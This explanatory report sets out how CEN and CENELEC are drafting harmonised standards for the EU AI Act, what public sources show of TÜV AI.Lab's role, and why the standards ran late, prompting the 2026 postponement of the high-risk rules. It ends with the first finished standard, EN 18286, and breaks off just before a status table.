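# TÜV AI.Lab and the European standards for the AI Act

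## What are harmonised standards, and who writes them for the AI Act?

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence and has been in force since 1 August 2024. Its most detailed requirements concern high-risk AI systems. A system counts as high-risk either because of its use, for example to select job applicants (Annex III of the Act), or because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that other EU laws already regulate, such as a medical device (Annex I). The Act sets out what providers of these systems must achieve, but largely leaves the methods to be specified in technical standards. Two European standards organisations, CEN and its electrotechnical counterpart CENELEC, are writing these standards at the request of the European Commission. TÜV AI.Lab, a joint venture of five German testing companies, also works on translating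 the Act's legal wording into criteria that a tester can apply.

### Goals in the law, methods in the standards

The EU has long regulated machines, toys and medical devices in this way. Under the New Legislative Framework, the common model for EU product laws, legislators set "essential requirements", the goals that a product must meet. Companies, researchers, associations and public authorities then work out the technical detail by consensus in the standards bodies. The work is divided this way because doing so leaves room for innovation and lets the detail follow the state of the art, according to *AI standardisation*, a guide from the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator. The standards are generally voluntary, and a manufacturer may meet the requirements in another way.

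Standards have to supply much of the detail that the Act leaves out. Article 15, for example, requires providers to build high-risk systems that reach "an appropriate level of accuracy", but it gives a company that sells software for reading X-rays no threshold or test procedure. Even "accuracy" needs a definition. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) defines it as a system's capability to perform the task for which its developers designed it, and separates this from statistical accuracy, which is only one possible measure. If one patient in a hundred is ill, a program that labels everyone healthy is right 99 times out of 100 but fails to detect the illness.

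The standards must therefore require providers to select metrics and levels of accuracy, declare them, and measure and validate them reliably, taking into account the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. In *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (October 2024), researchers at the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's scientific service, doubted that anyone could prescribe metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system. They wanted general rules for how a provider shows that its chosen metrics suit the purpose, with more specific standards for fields such as computer vision and language processing. Human oversight measures can range from clearer displays to operator training, and here too the researchers wanted a standard to specify how a provider selects, implements and tests them, with real people in the test where necessary.

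### What Article 40 grants

A harmonised standard is a European standard that CEN or CENELEC writes at the European Commission's request to give technical detail to a law. Its legal weight comes from the presumption of conformity. Under *Article 40*, as worded on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a high-risk system that conforms to such a standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. The Commission says that, in practice, this shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, which have to disprove conformity.

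The presumption of conformity applies only to the requirements a standard covers, so a provider that follows a standard on logging is not presumed to meet the requirements on human oversight. The Commission requires each harmonised standard to include an "Annex Z", which matches its clauses to the articles of the Act and lists what the standard leaves uncovered. The presumption begins only when the Commission has published the standard's reference in the Official Journal of the EU, though a finished standard may be good engineering advice before then. The JRC researchers pointed out that a document consisting only of recommendations cannot provide the presumption.

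The sentence in Article 40 that creates the presumption of conformity refers to Section 2 of the Act's third chapter, which sets out the technical requirements for the system itself. The provider's duty to run a quality management system (Article 17) is in Section 3. A later paragraph of Article 40, about standards that serve both the AI Act and older product laws, does mention a presumption for both sections. The legal effect of a harmonised standard is therefore less clear for quality management than for accuracy or logging.

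If suitable standards do not arrive, the Commission can instead adopt "common specifications", which are technical rules that it sets itself by implementing act. The European Commission's *Article 41* sets two conditions. First, the request for standards must have failed, because the standards bodies refused it, missed the deadline, or delivered standards that departed from the request or dealt insufficiently with fundamental rights. Second, the Official Journal must contain no reference to a suitable standard, with none likely within a reasonable period. Common specifications carry the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards, and the Commission must repeal them once it references a standard on the same requirements. They are less optional than harmonised standards, though, because a provider that departs from them has to justify that its own solution is at least equivalent.

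A conformity assessment is the procedure that shows whether a system meets the law's requirements. It is carried out by either the provider or a notified body, which is an independent testing or certification body that a member state has designated to do such assessments under an EU law. For some systems, whether the provider may do without a notified body depends on the use of harmonised standards.

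### The Commission's order

The Commission first sent CEN and CENELEC a standardisation request in May 2023, when the AI Act was still a proposal. In June 2025 it repealed that request and issued a new one that fits the final law and covers the same ten subjects. The table lists each subject with the main articles it supports and the documents with matching titles in Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet that Luxembourg's standards body issued in July 2026. "EN" marks a European standard and "prEN" a draft.

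| Subject of the request | Article | Main document, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | prEN 18228 |
| Governance and quality of datasets | 10 | prEN 18284; prEN 18283 on bias |
| Record keeping through logging | 12 | prEN 18229-1 |
| Transparency and information for users | 13 | prEN 18229-2 |
| Human oversight | 14 | prEN 18229-3 |
| Accuracy | 15(3) | prEN 18281, for computer vision |
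| Robustness | 15(4) | no separate title among the major drafts |
| Cybersecurity | 15(5) | prEN 18282 |
| Quality management, including monitoring after sale | 17 | EN 18286 |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | prEN 18285 |

For nine of the ten subjects, the European Commission ordered harmonised standards, with supplementary documents if necessary. For the last, conformity assessment, it let CEN and CENELEC choose between a harmonised standard and another kind of document. Either must cover both providers that assess themselves and outside assessors. Technical documentation (Article 11) is not listed as a separate subject, and the Commission wants the other standards, above all the one on quality management, to cover it.

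CEN and CENELEC prefer to adopt existing international standards where they can. The best-known candidate was ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for managing AI within an organisation, but the Commission rejected it early as a basis for the AI Act. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chairs the European committee, explained the mismatches at a webinar of the German standards bodies in July 2024 (Hallensleben 2024, *Europäische KI-Normung*). He said that the Act concerns a product rather than an organisation. It also needs risk to mean the severity of a harm combined with its probability, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 treats risk as uncertainty. Finally, ISO/IEC 42001 collects good practice, which falls short of the measurable and enforceable requirements the Act calls for. A large part of the work therefore had to start from new text.

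### How a draft becomes a harmonised standard

The ordinary path has these stages:

1. The committee opens a work item and assigns it to a working group. For the conformity assessment draft, prEN 18285, the project record at DIN, the German Institute for Standardization, gives 16 October 2024 as the start and names the responsible groups in Europe and Germany.
2. Experts write the text. The working group usually forms a smaller task group for each project. In October 2025 the boards of CEN and CENELEC exceptionally asked for an additional small drafting group, made up of experts already active in the committee, to finish six of the most delayed drafts.
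3. The draft goes to public enquiry. National standards bodies vote on it, and anyone with an interest can comment through them. In Germany the public usually has four months for objections to a planned standard, and companies can register with DIN to read and comment on drafts.
4. The working group goes through the comments and revises the text, a stage known as comment resolution.
5. The national bodies normally hold a Formal Vote on the result, and CEN and CENELEC then publish the standard. CEN and CENELEC (2025) allowed the AI drafts to skip this vote after a positive enquiry, in which case the comments wait for the next version.
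6. The Commission examines the published standard against the Act and against its own request.
7. If satisfied, it publishes the reference in the Official Journal, and the presumption of conformity begins.

Work can move quickly when a text already exists. JTC 21, the European committee, is also adopting ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard in its own right, despite its poor fit with the Act. *Informationstechnik*, DIN's project record for that adoption, lists a start date of 4 September 2025 and a published draft from November 2025. JTC 21 has to write the conformity assessment draft itself, and that draft was still under development in July 2026, 21 months after its start.

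The Commission starts to form a view before stage six. Several EU officials hold the role of "European Counsellor" in JTC 21. They attend its plenary, working group and task group meetings and point out problems early, but do not draft the standards. The Commission can also threaten to adopt common specifications. In 2024 Hallensleben said that one way to bring divided experts to agreement was to remind them that common specifications would have unwelcome effects for all sides.

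### JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC set up Joint Technical Committee 21, "Artificial Intelligence", in June 2021. It has five working groups, listed here with the country that provided each group's convenor, or leader, in July 2024. Group 1 (France) advises on strategy and writes no standards. Group 2 (Luxembourg) covers operational aspects and matters most to testing bodies, because its work includes quality management, risk management and conformity assessment. Group 3 (United Kingdom) covers engineering aspects such as data quality, bias and accuracy. Group 4 (France) covers foundational and societal aspects, and group 5 (Germany) covers cybersecurity.

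In July 2024 the committee had 140 experts working in it directly. By January 2026 it had about 200, from some 25 countries, with more than 1,000 others active at national level, according to Hallensleben (2026) in *Standards as a pathway to AI Act compliance and beyond*. He called this a record size and attributed it to the breadth of interests and applications and to the high profile of AI. The same breadth makes consensus hard. Hallensleben lists fundamental divergences between industry and civil society, between large and small companies, and between the safety and security communities. As of July 2026, Portail Qualité counted 18 published JTC 21 documents and 35 in development, many of them outside the core set in the table above.

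### The German committee

Experts apply to join JTC 21 through their national standards body, not as private individuals. Each country has a mirror committee that forms the country's position on the European drafts. Germany's is NA 043-01-42 GA, a joint committee of DIN and DKE, the German commission for electrical, electronic and information technologies. It dates from January 2018 and became a joint committee in 2021. It had more than 100 experts in November 2022 (DIN, 2023).

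The German committee does its detailed work in subgroups. At the July 2024 webinar where Hallensleben spoke, the committee's chair, Peter Deussen of Microsoft, showed which subgroup followed which European project. Subgroup 02, "Foundational standards and conformity", followed quality management, risk management and conformity assessment, the same three projects as working group 2 in JTC 21. The match is partly a coincidence, because the German committee copies its structure from the international AI committee of ISO and IEC and assigns European projects to subgroups case by case.

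Four subgroups were active at the end of 2025, by the account in DIN's *Jahresbericht 2025*, the annual report of the responsible DIN standards committee:

| Subgroup | Leader, December 2025 | Meetings in 2025 | JTC 21 projects in July 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02 Foundational standards and conformity | Wei Wei | 11 | quality management, risk management, conformity assessment |
| 03 Data | Martin Saerbeck | 8 | data quality, bias |
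| 04 Trustworthiness | Lukas Höhndorf | 9 | trustworthiness framework |
| 05 Applications | Stefan Arntzen, Annegrit Seyerlein-Klug | 7 | cybersecurity, accuracy in computer vision |

Deussen still chaired the whole committee, which met eight times that year. The committee now only prepares plenary meetings and discusses standards policy in general, leaving every project to the subgroups. Subgroup 01, "AI quality and test methods", is the only one with testing in its name. It dates from March 2022 but was already inactive by July 2024, and DIN's *KI-Qualität und Prüfverfahren* lists it as dormant. Subgroups 02 and 04 took over most of its topics.

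Suppose an engineer at a German testing company finds a clause in the conformity assessment draft that no auditor could check. The engineer raises it in subgroup 02, whose members discuss it and, if they agree, work out a common view. German experts in working group 2 then argue for the change at the group's meetings, which take place several times a year and sometimes monthly. Matters for the whole committee go to its plenary, which meets two or three times a year and where German delegates present the national position. DIN can also submit the comment with Germany's vote in the public enquiry. None of these steps guarantees the change, because the other countries' experts have to accept it.

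Influence also depends on who drafts the text. Seyerlein-Klug, who led working group 5, complained at the webinar that too few experts, especially Germans, were doing so, and summed up the consequence as "wer schreibt, der bleibt" (whoever writes, stays). Deussen's slides listed the groups that dominated discussion at the time as civil society organisations, universities and research institutes, the IT industry, consultancies and medical device makers. Testing companies were not among them. At the same event, Susanne Kuch of DAkkS, the German accreditation body, urged conformity assessment bodies to take an active part at the European level.

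## What has TÜV AI.Lab contributed to the standards?

TÜV AI.Lab says that it actively supports the development of AI standards, but public sources do not show how. They show no seat for the company in JTC 21 or its German mirror committee, and no draft passage written by its staff. Its publicly visible work is outside the official standards. The company helped to write a voluntary quality standard for low-risk AI, has tasks in an EU project, and campaigns for independent testing.

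### The company and its relatives

TÜV stands for *Technischer Überwachungsverein*, or technical inspection association. Germans know the TÜV companies best for the roadworthiness test that cars undergo every two years, but the companies also test industrial products. *KI macht Fehler. Wie der TÜV sie daran hindern will* (Jürgens, 2026), an article in the weekly DIE ZEIT, describes testers who throw hailstones at solar panels and drive over charging cables to see how much crushing they withstand.

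Five of these companies (TÜV Süd, TÜV Rheinland, TÜV Nord, TÜV Hessen and TÜV Thüringen) founded TÜV AI.Lab in October 2023 as an independent joint venture. In *TÜV AI.Lab GmbH*, its partner profile for the EU project EUSAiR, the company says it wants to help turn AI law into working practice and to establish Europe as a leading location for AI that is safe and deserves trust. For this purpose it develops conformity criteria that can be measured, along with test methods. For software that reads X-rays, a criterion might be the largest share of ill patients the program may miss, and the test method would measure that share in a way any laboratory could repeat. Franziska Weindauer is the chief executive. The profile also lists Alexander von Janowski, who manages AI certification, and Leonie Löbenberg, an AI solution architect.

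In September 2022 TÜV-Verband, the association that represents the TÜV companies in politics, told the Bundestag's digital committee about a "TÜV AI Lab". According to the association's *Stellungnahme zum Fragenkatalog* (2022), the lab aimed to identify the technical and regulatory demands that AI brings and to support future standards for testing safety-critical AI. Support for standards was therefore part of the plan a year before the joint venture existed. However, the association described the lab as its own instrument, so its statements from that time are not statements by the later company.

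Other organisations with TÜV in their names also work on AI, and their results are easily mistaken for TÜV AI.Lab's. TÜV SÜD, one of TÜV AI.Lab's five owners, has developed a test mark for low-risk AI. The mark's first uses include driverless transport vehicles in warehouses and algorithms that help automatic sliding doors save energy. TÜV AUSTRIA, which is not an owner, offers a framework called TRUSTED AI and has published a white paper on certifiable AI systems with two research partners.

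### The record in the standards committees

DIN's *How to participate* expressly includes testing bodies among the groups that can take part in the committees. The closest thing to a public check on whether TÜV AI.Lab does so is the list of office-holders in DIN's annual report for 2025. Besides the chair and subgroup leaders already named, the list includes only the deputy chair, Martin Meyer. Weindauer, von Janowski and Löbenberg are not on it.

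That shows little more than that these three people held no leading post at the end of 2025. DIN does not give the office-holders' employers or list ordinary members, and the EUSAiR profile may not cover all of the company's staff. An engineer from TÜV AI.Lab could have attended every meeting of the subgroup on conformity that year without being named in the report.

The July 2024 webinar where Hallensleben spoke also included a talk on AI Act standards from the testing industry's point of view. The speaker was Susanne Kuch, who came from the accreditation body DAkkS rather than a testing company. She complained that there were hardly any scientifically sound methods for testing AI models, and that testers lacked metrics and good reference data. She wanted conformity assessment bodies to tell JTC 21 which methods were robust enough to standardise.

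Two months later, TÜV AI.Lab described much the same problem at an event on AI in small and medium-sized companies. In their session, *Prüfung und Zertifizierung von KI in der Praxis*, whose slides DIN hosts, Weindauer and von Janowski (2024) said that many areas had no established test procedures, metrics or benchmarks. They also pointed out that nobody can calculate a failure probability for an AI model and that testers have few statistics from past cases. A single certificate does not last, because developers change their systems often and some systems go on learning after release. Weindauer and von Janowski therefore called for continuous monitoring and, in some cases, recertification. This is the kind of knowledge that Kuch had asked for. But the session was for companies that wanted to understand the AI Act, with an exercise in sorting systems into risk classes, and is not evidence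 that the same points reached a drafting group.

The table grades each possible contribution by the best evidence for it: a committee document, a statement by TÜV AI.Lab, or no evidence.

| Possible contribution | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Support for AI standards in general | The company's profile at EUSAiR, which gives no committee or project | Stated by TÜV AI.Lab |
| Leading post in the German committee | No match in the 2025 list from DIN | Not found |
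| Ordinary seat in the German committee or JTC 21 | No member list available | Not found |
| Text for a draft, or comments on one | None | Not found |
| Talk at the DIN/DKE webinar, July 2024 | Someone else spoke for the testing industry | Not found |
| Session on testing AI, September 2024 | Slides by Weindauer and von Janowski on DIN's website | Documented, but not committee work |

No item reaches the top grade. But "not found" is weak evidence of absence, because much of the process is closed. Working papers do not seem to circulate freely before the public enquiry. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reports that the Dutch expert Koen Holtman wrote a style guide for contributions on risk and designed it so that JTC 21 members could share it freely with outsiders, which suggests that they cannot share everything. Even a finished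 European standard identifies only the responsible committee, not the individuals who wrote the text.

Experts can disclose their committee roles even though the drafts are confidential. At the July 2024 webinar, Kuch's slides listed her as project editor of an international standard, ISO/IEC 42006, and Annegrit Seyerlein-Klug's listed her as convenor of JTC 21's cybersecurity group. Weindauer and von Janowski listed no such role in their slides. A prominent position in the committees would probably have left some public record by now, but ordinary membership or a few comments on a draft could easily have left none.

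### The MISSION KI quality standard

TÜV AI.Lab's best-documented technical work is its part in MISSION KI, a German national initiative for AI and the data economy. VDE's *Newly founded MISSION KI initiative develops seal of approval for artificial intelligence* (2023) announced the launch in November 2023, a month after TÜV AI.Lab was founded. VDE is the German association for electrical, electronic and information technologies. Manfred Rauhmeier of acatech, the national academy of science and engineering, presented six partners: TÜV AI.Lab, VDE, PwC Germany, the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, the company CertifAI and the AI Quality & Testing Hub. The state of Hesse and VDE had founded the Hub in partnership with TÜV-Verband.

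Two years later, on 26 November 2025, the partners presented a voluntary quality standard and an online testing portal for AI systems below the high-risk threshold. VDE's *Verifiable AI quality* (2025) describes how the standard works. Its six quality dimensions cover principles such as transparency, non-discrimination and reliability, and are broken down into criteria and verifiable measures. A company first analyses its system's protection needs to determine which requirements matter most. For instance, discrimination might need close attention in a program that sorts job-related emails, but not in one that predicts when a machine needs oil. The company then works through the criteria step by step, without needing an outside tester, and receives a report on how far the system meets them and where it could improve.

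The MISSION KI standard gives no presumption of conformity, because CEN and CENELEC did not write it at the Commission's request and it covers systems to which the Act's high-risk requirements do not apply. The Act requires only transparency for limited-risk AI. The report is instead meant to help a provider in talks with investors and customers, and in public tenders. VDE credits the partners jointly, so it is unclear which criteria or tests TÜV AI.Lab devised.

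People who know the MISSION KI criteria could bring them into a working group on official standards, but there is no published example of this. Some themes of the MISSION KI work, including transparency and reliability, overlap with subjects in the Commission's request. The organisations also overlap. VDE and DIN are the two parent organisations of DKE, and Hallensleben, the chair of JTC 21, was VDE's head of AI and digital trust in July 2024.

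DIN and DKE also opened a more formal route through IDiS, their joint initiative for digital standards. In September 2024, *Vorstellung der Ad-Hoc-Gruppe KI-Prüfung* (Heß, 2024) introduced an ad hoc group on AI testing. Heß, who worked for acatech and MISSION KI, listed the MISSION KI quality standard and test procedure among the existing work that the group should connect with. The group wants standards whose requirements a computer can read. A test platform would take the required value from the standard, measure the AI system with standardised tools and test data, and compare the result with the required value. This comparison could support a provider's own declaration or a certificate.

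At a workshop that November, the group proposed trying this out with the MISSION KI standard, then called the "minimum standard" (slides in DKE's *SMART Standards für skalierbare KI-Prüfung*, 2024). It had not yet chosen an AI system or a field of use. The speakers came from DKE, MISSION KI and Fraunhofer IAIS, and none came from TÜV AI.Lab. The method also works only for unambiguous, measurable requirements. Heß listed the properties of organisations, processes and data collection among the things a machine cannot check, which would exclude much of a quality management standard. IDiS is not part of JTC 21, so even if the trial succeeded, someone would still have to propose the result to the European committee.

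### The role in EUSAiR

TÜV AI.Lab is also a partner in EUSAiR, an EU project on regulatory sandboxes, in which providers test AI systems under authorities' supervision. In its profile, the company describes its role as contributing to "operational requirements and compliance standards" in two tasks of the project's third work package, T3.1 and T3.2. This is the closest thing on record to a claim of writing standards, but it refers to the project's own output, and the profile mentions neither CEN-CENELEC nor a draft that would use the results. Experience from sandboxes could help JTC 21 by showing which requirements providers misunderstand or cannot test, but it would have to go through the same working groups and national committees as any other proposal.

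### Positions on testing and standards

TÜV AI.Lab has taken its clearest political positions together with TÜV-Verband, and the association goes further on its own. In its 2022 statement, TÜV-Verband demanded that a notified body check every high-risk system before it reaches the market. The draft law at the time let providers assess most Annex III systems themselves, and required an outside check of remote biometric identification only if the provider had not applied harmonised standards. The association argued that an outside tester has no stake in the result, and that manufacturers often lack the skills or equipment for a full test. It also pointed to medical devices and lifts, for which EU law already requires outside testers. These arguments are serious, but the association's members sell such tests.

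TÜV-Verband was content with the usual division of labour between the law and the standards bodies, and saw no need for a separate chapter on standards in the Act. It did want standards and test requirements to take more account of the social effects of AI. It also thought that lawmakers and standards bodies had more to do before testers could turn ethical principles into practical test methods. In June 2026 it also warned that if testing bodies are not accredited (officially confirmed as competent) in time, companies may be unable to market their products lawfully when new rules start to apply.

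The slides by Weindauer and von Janowski include a simplified decision tree that follows the law as it stood, with an outside test for the products in Section A of Annex I and an internal check for the systems in Annex III. In these slides, they do not demand outside testing of all high-risk AI.

TÜV AI.Lab and TÜV-Verband published a joint white paper in 2026, *Frontier-KI sicher gestalten*, on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. It calls for independent tests, building up dedicated testing expertise and an internationally binding safety framework. Frontier AI is outside the ten subjects of the Commission's request, which all concern high-risk systems. A binding international framework would also need agreement between governments, which a European standards committee cannot bring about.

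### The dispute over Annex I

In March 2026 TÜV AI.Lab took a public position on a question that directly affects which products the standards cover. Annex I of the AI Act has two parts. Section A covers products such as machinery, toys, lifts and medical devices, and AI in these products must meet the Act's own high-risk requirements if the product needs an outside test. Section B covers products such as cars, aircraft, trains and ships, where the AI requirements have to come through each sector's own rules. In 2024 Weindauer and von Janowski marked AI systems in Section B products as high-risk but "currently" without requirements. During the negotiations on the Digital Omnibus on AI, the amendment that later postponed the high-risk rules, some proposals would have moved the Section A products to Section B.

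Nine organisations opposed this in an open letter of 11 March, *Keine Fragmentierung der EU KI-Regulierung* (2026). TÜV AI.Lab and TÜV-Verband signed separately. The other signatories were DEKRA, a rival testing company, and six research and civil society organisations: the AI Policy Lab at Umeå University, AlgorithmWatch, ALLAI, ForHumanity, the Open Knowledge Foundation and The Future Society. None of TÜV AI.Lab's five owners signed in its own name. TÜV-Verband sent the letter to members of the Bundestag, the Chancellery and four ministries, according to its lobby register entry, *Evaluierung des EU-Vorschlags COM(2025) 836 (Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026).

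The signatories argued that the move would increase bureaucracy. Lawmakers would have to write AI requirements afresh into many separate product laws, with no guarantee of when or whether they would finish, and companies could face different standards, timetables and test procedures. Most existing product laws, such as those on toys and pressure equipment, contain no specific AI requirements. The signatories said that even the laws on medical devices and machinery, which deal with software, leave out central AI risks such as robustness and data governance. They accepted that the rules needed simplifying, but wanted guidelines on how the Act and the product laws fit together.

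BDI, the federation of German industry, had argued the opposite a day before the letter in *Digital Fitness Check* (Dose, Halada, Heckler and colleagues, 2026). It proposed merging the two sections of Annex I and applying the more flexible Section B approach to all of it. BDI argued that the standards were arriving more slowly than expected and that manufacturers could not tell whether they would clash with existing sector standards. It added that notified bodies for machinery and medical devices were already working at capacity, and that extra AI checks could delay products in industries where Europe is strong. BDI also wanted 24 more months for all high-risk requirements, saying that companies would depend on up to 35 harmonised standards and typically needed at least a year to implement a single one.

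Both sides promised simpler rules and disagreed mainly about the period before each sector has its own AI requirements. BDI saw this period as time to fit AI rules into procedures that already work, while the letter's signatories saw it as a gap in protection with no fixed end. BDI partly addressed the fear of fragmentation by proposing to forbid sector rules from going beyond the AI Act. This would stop sectors from adding extra duties but would not require any sector to adopt AI requirements.

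The two camps were closer on the shortage of testers. TÜV-Verband lobbied for workable procedures for designating notified bodies and for building up national testing structures quickly. BDI wanted a body that already tests medical devices, for example, to be able to add AI to its existing designation through a check of only what is new.

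## Why are the standards late, and where do they stand?

CEN and CENELEC originally had until April 2025 to deliver the standards. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated on 21 October 2026, reports that only one, EN 18286 on quality management, had reached the Official Journal by then and that the rest were still in development. The committee has to agree on methods that often have no established practice behind them, and few of its many members write the standards. The delay led the EU to postpone the high-risk rules.

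### The missed deadlines

The final text of the AI Act appeared in July 2024, fourteen months after the Commission's first request and only nine months before the standards were due. The plan in 2024 was to have drafts by the end of that year and publish the standards by the end of 2025, which would already have been eight months late.

In April 2025 CEN and CENELEC announced that the work would run into 2026. *EU Commission ready to step in if AI standards delayed* (Kroet, Euronews, April 2025) quotes Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier as saying that the Commission might offer "temporary alternative solutions" to guide providers. He added that companies could develop high-risk systems without the standards, though compliance would take more effort.

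The new request of June 2025 moved the deadline to August 2026, according to a presentation on the website of the Council of the EU. The Parliament's briefing gives August 2025, which would have left CEN and CENELEC only two months. The first high-risk requirements were also due to apply in August 2026, so even standards finished on time would have given providers no time to use them beforehand. In October 2025 the boards of CEN and CENELEC set the fourth quarter of 2026 as their target.

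### Many members, few writers

Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, describes JTC 21 as the largest and most inclusive committee anyone in European standardisation has seen, but size alone does not explain the delay. In *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, Smith also reports heated disputes among the committee's experts over working methods, participation rules and governance.

About 200 people registered for the committee's plenary meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025. Commission officials told them that the delays were largely due to a shortage of technical expertise, according to the December 2025 newsletter of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC). The newsletter's notes on individual drafts support this. The dataset standard needed more contributions, and the editorial team for conformity assessment had just been restarted. The risk management working group was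 reviewing more than 400 requests to reconsider points in the text, and a large committee can raise objections much faster than a few editors can deal with them.

The subject is also unusually hard to standardise. A technical standard normally records what competent practitioners already do, but Smith points out that the Commission has asked for some standards where no state of the art exists. Kuch describes the same problem in testing, where testers lack sound methods and good reference data. More meetings cannot solve this problem if researchers have yet to develop the tests.

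The drafts also have to satisfy the European Commission. About a dozen officials reviewed all of them in February 2025, the Commission told the European Ombudsman a year later. The main problems were the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. The Commission's checklist calls for wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices and for tests that others can reproduce. This conflicts with the usual way committees reach consensus, which is to settle disputes by leaving several options open.

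An unfavourable review can delay a standard, as happened with the cybersecurity draft. Working group 5 finished aligning the draft with the other groups in autumn 2025 and sent it to the Commission for a preview before the public enquiry. The Commission listed the improvements it would need before it could give a presumption of conformity, and the drafting team began a comprehensive rewrite.

Standards in other fields have also been late. Smith cites the Radio Equipment Directive, under which certain cybersecurity duties had no harmonised standard until 2025, so nearly all manufacturers had to plan for an outside assessment. The revision of a cement standard, EN 197-1, has taken more than a decade. These cases make the AI delay look less like a failure specific to JTC 21, but they also suggest that the original two-year deadline was never realistic.

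### Why ISO/IEC 42001 could not fill the gap

ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard, could have saved the committee some of this work if it had met Article 17's requirements for a quality management system. By May 2024 the AI Office, the Commission department that oversees the Act, had indicated that the standard was not fully aligned with the final law, according to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. The Commission later formally assessed the standard and ruled it unsuitable for Article 17 because of basic differences in the concept of risk and the purpose of the management system.

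ISO/IEC 42001 treats risk as uncertainty, so the company that sells software for reading X-rays might list a delayed launch, a lost contract or damage to its reputation alongside harm to patients, and decide how to manage each. Under the AI Act, risk depends on how often the software misses a tumour and what then happens to the patient. The company could therefore manage risk well in the ISO sense and still sell software that puts patients at too much risk.

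The management systems also have different aims. ISO/IEC 42001 helps an organisation pursue its own objectives for AI responsibly, whereas Article 17 is meant to ensure that the systems a provider sells comply with the law. Hallensleben's contrast between an organisation and a product needs qualifying, because Article 17 also regulates the organisation, as does EN 18286, the standard that JTC 21 wrote for it. But the Act regulates the organisation's procedures because they affect the product.

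JTC 21 nevertheless put ISO/IEC 42001 to public enquiry from 20 November 2025 to 12 February 2026, for adoption as an ordinary European standard. A certificate under it may impress customers or help a company organise its work, but it gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

### The emergency measures of October 2025

The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, which oversee all their committees, intervened twice in the autumn of 2025. On 30 September they stopped JTC 21 from registering new projects unrelated to the Commission's request. The pause was to last until the working groups had dealt with the enquiry comments on the requested standards. It freed experts for the urgent drafts but delayed other work that the market might want.

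The package of 14–16 October went further. It included a small drafting group for six late drafts and the option to skip the Formal Vote after a positive enquiry. Some experts in the working groups raised concerns, according to the November 2025 issue of ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*. The chair of JTC 21 responded with an implementation plan meant to take those concerns into account.

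The objection to the measures is that they weaken consensus at both the start and the end of the process. A small group decides the content of the first complete text, and everyone else then has to argue for changes to settled wording. National bodies also lose the chance to vote on the final version. Under the boards' decision, comments from an enquiry with a positive result are held over to the standard's next edition. If a consumer group showed during such an enquiry that a test for bias overlooks older people, the first edition could still include that test, and providers could use that edition to help show compliance once the Commission cites it.

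CEN and CENELEC answered that the measures were exceptional and temporary. They said the working groups would be able to comment on each draft before the enquiry, the enquiry would stay open to everyone, and JTC 21 would start on the next version immediately after publication. They had also consulted the four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, environmental interests and trade unions in European standardisation.

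These safeguards protect the right to comment more than they ensure that comments influence the standards, which depends largely on how JTC 21 uses its new freedom. The calendar it presented in Copenhagen still included time for resolving comments after each enquiry, with strict limits, so the committee did not plan to set every comment aside.

### How the delay changed the law

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, under which providers would have to comply with the high-risk rules only once standards and other support were available. The Parliament and the Council adopted the amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), on 8 July 2026. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before the rules for Annex III systems would have started to apply.

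| High-risk systems | Original date | New date | Postponement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex III, for example software that selects job applicants | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| Annex I, for example AI in medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The amendment lists the missing standards as one reason for the postponement. Lawmakers gave industry part of the 24 extra months BDI had asked for. As a result, job applicants and patients must wait longer for the protection promised in the Act, even where a provider could have complied without any standard.

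Under the Commission's first idea, the rules would have waited for the standards, so anyone who slowed down JTC 21 would also have postponed the law. With fixed dates, the rules apply whether or not the committee has finished, so the risk of further delay falls on providers, who have to demonstrate compliance in some other way if there is no standard.

In February 2026 the Commission said that it was not planning common specifications but could issue guidance to fill the gaps. It would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate. As a stopgap, JTC 21 has been preparing a technical report on the structure and expected content of the coming standards. The report could help companies prepare but would have no legal effect.

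### EN 18286, the first finished standard

EN 18286, "Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes", supports Article 17. Working group 2 agreed on the draft unanimously on 14 October 2025, and the public enquiry ran until 22 January 2026. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, after the Commission published Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives the adoption and effective dates. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that the Commission announced the publication on 19 October.

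The standard sets requirements, with guidance, for how a provider defines, implements and maintains its quality management system. It applies across all sectors, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). BSI, the British standards body, lists the activities that the Act expects such a system to cover:

- regulatory compliance
- design and development
- data management and risk management
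- testing and validation
- technical documentation
- monitoring after sale
- the management of changes.

For the X-ray company, this means deciding in advance who does what and keeping records of it. If its engineers retrain the model on images from a new type of scanner, its procedures should set out who assesses the change, which tests they repeat and who approves the release. After the sale, someone has to collect reports of missed tumours and pass them back to the developers. EN 18286 gives the company a framework for these procedures. Guidance on how to choose a metric or judge whether the training images represent the patients should come from the standards on accuracy and data.

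By citing EN 18286 in the Official Journal, the Commission has signalled that it considers the standard adequate for its purpose. The citation does not settle how far the presumption of conformity in Article 40 extends for quality management. Providers of Annex III systems have more than thirteen months from that citation until they must comply.

### Where the other standards stand

The table combines ETUC's report of the committee's position in December 2025 with the Parliament's count of 21 October 2026. The enquiry dates ETUC gave were plans, which JTC 21 updated regularly.

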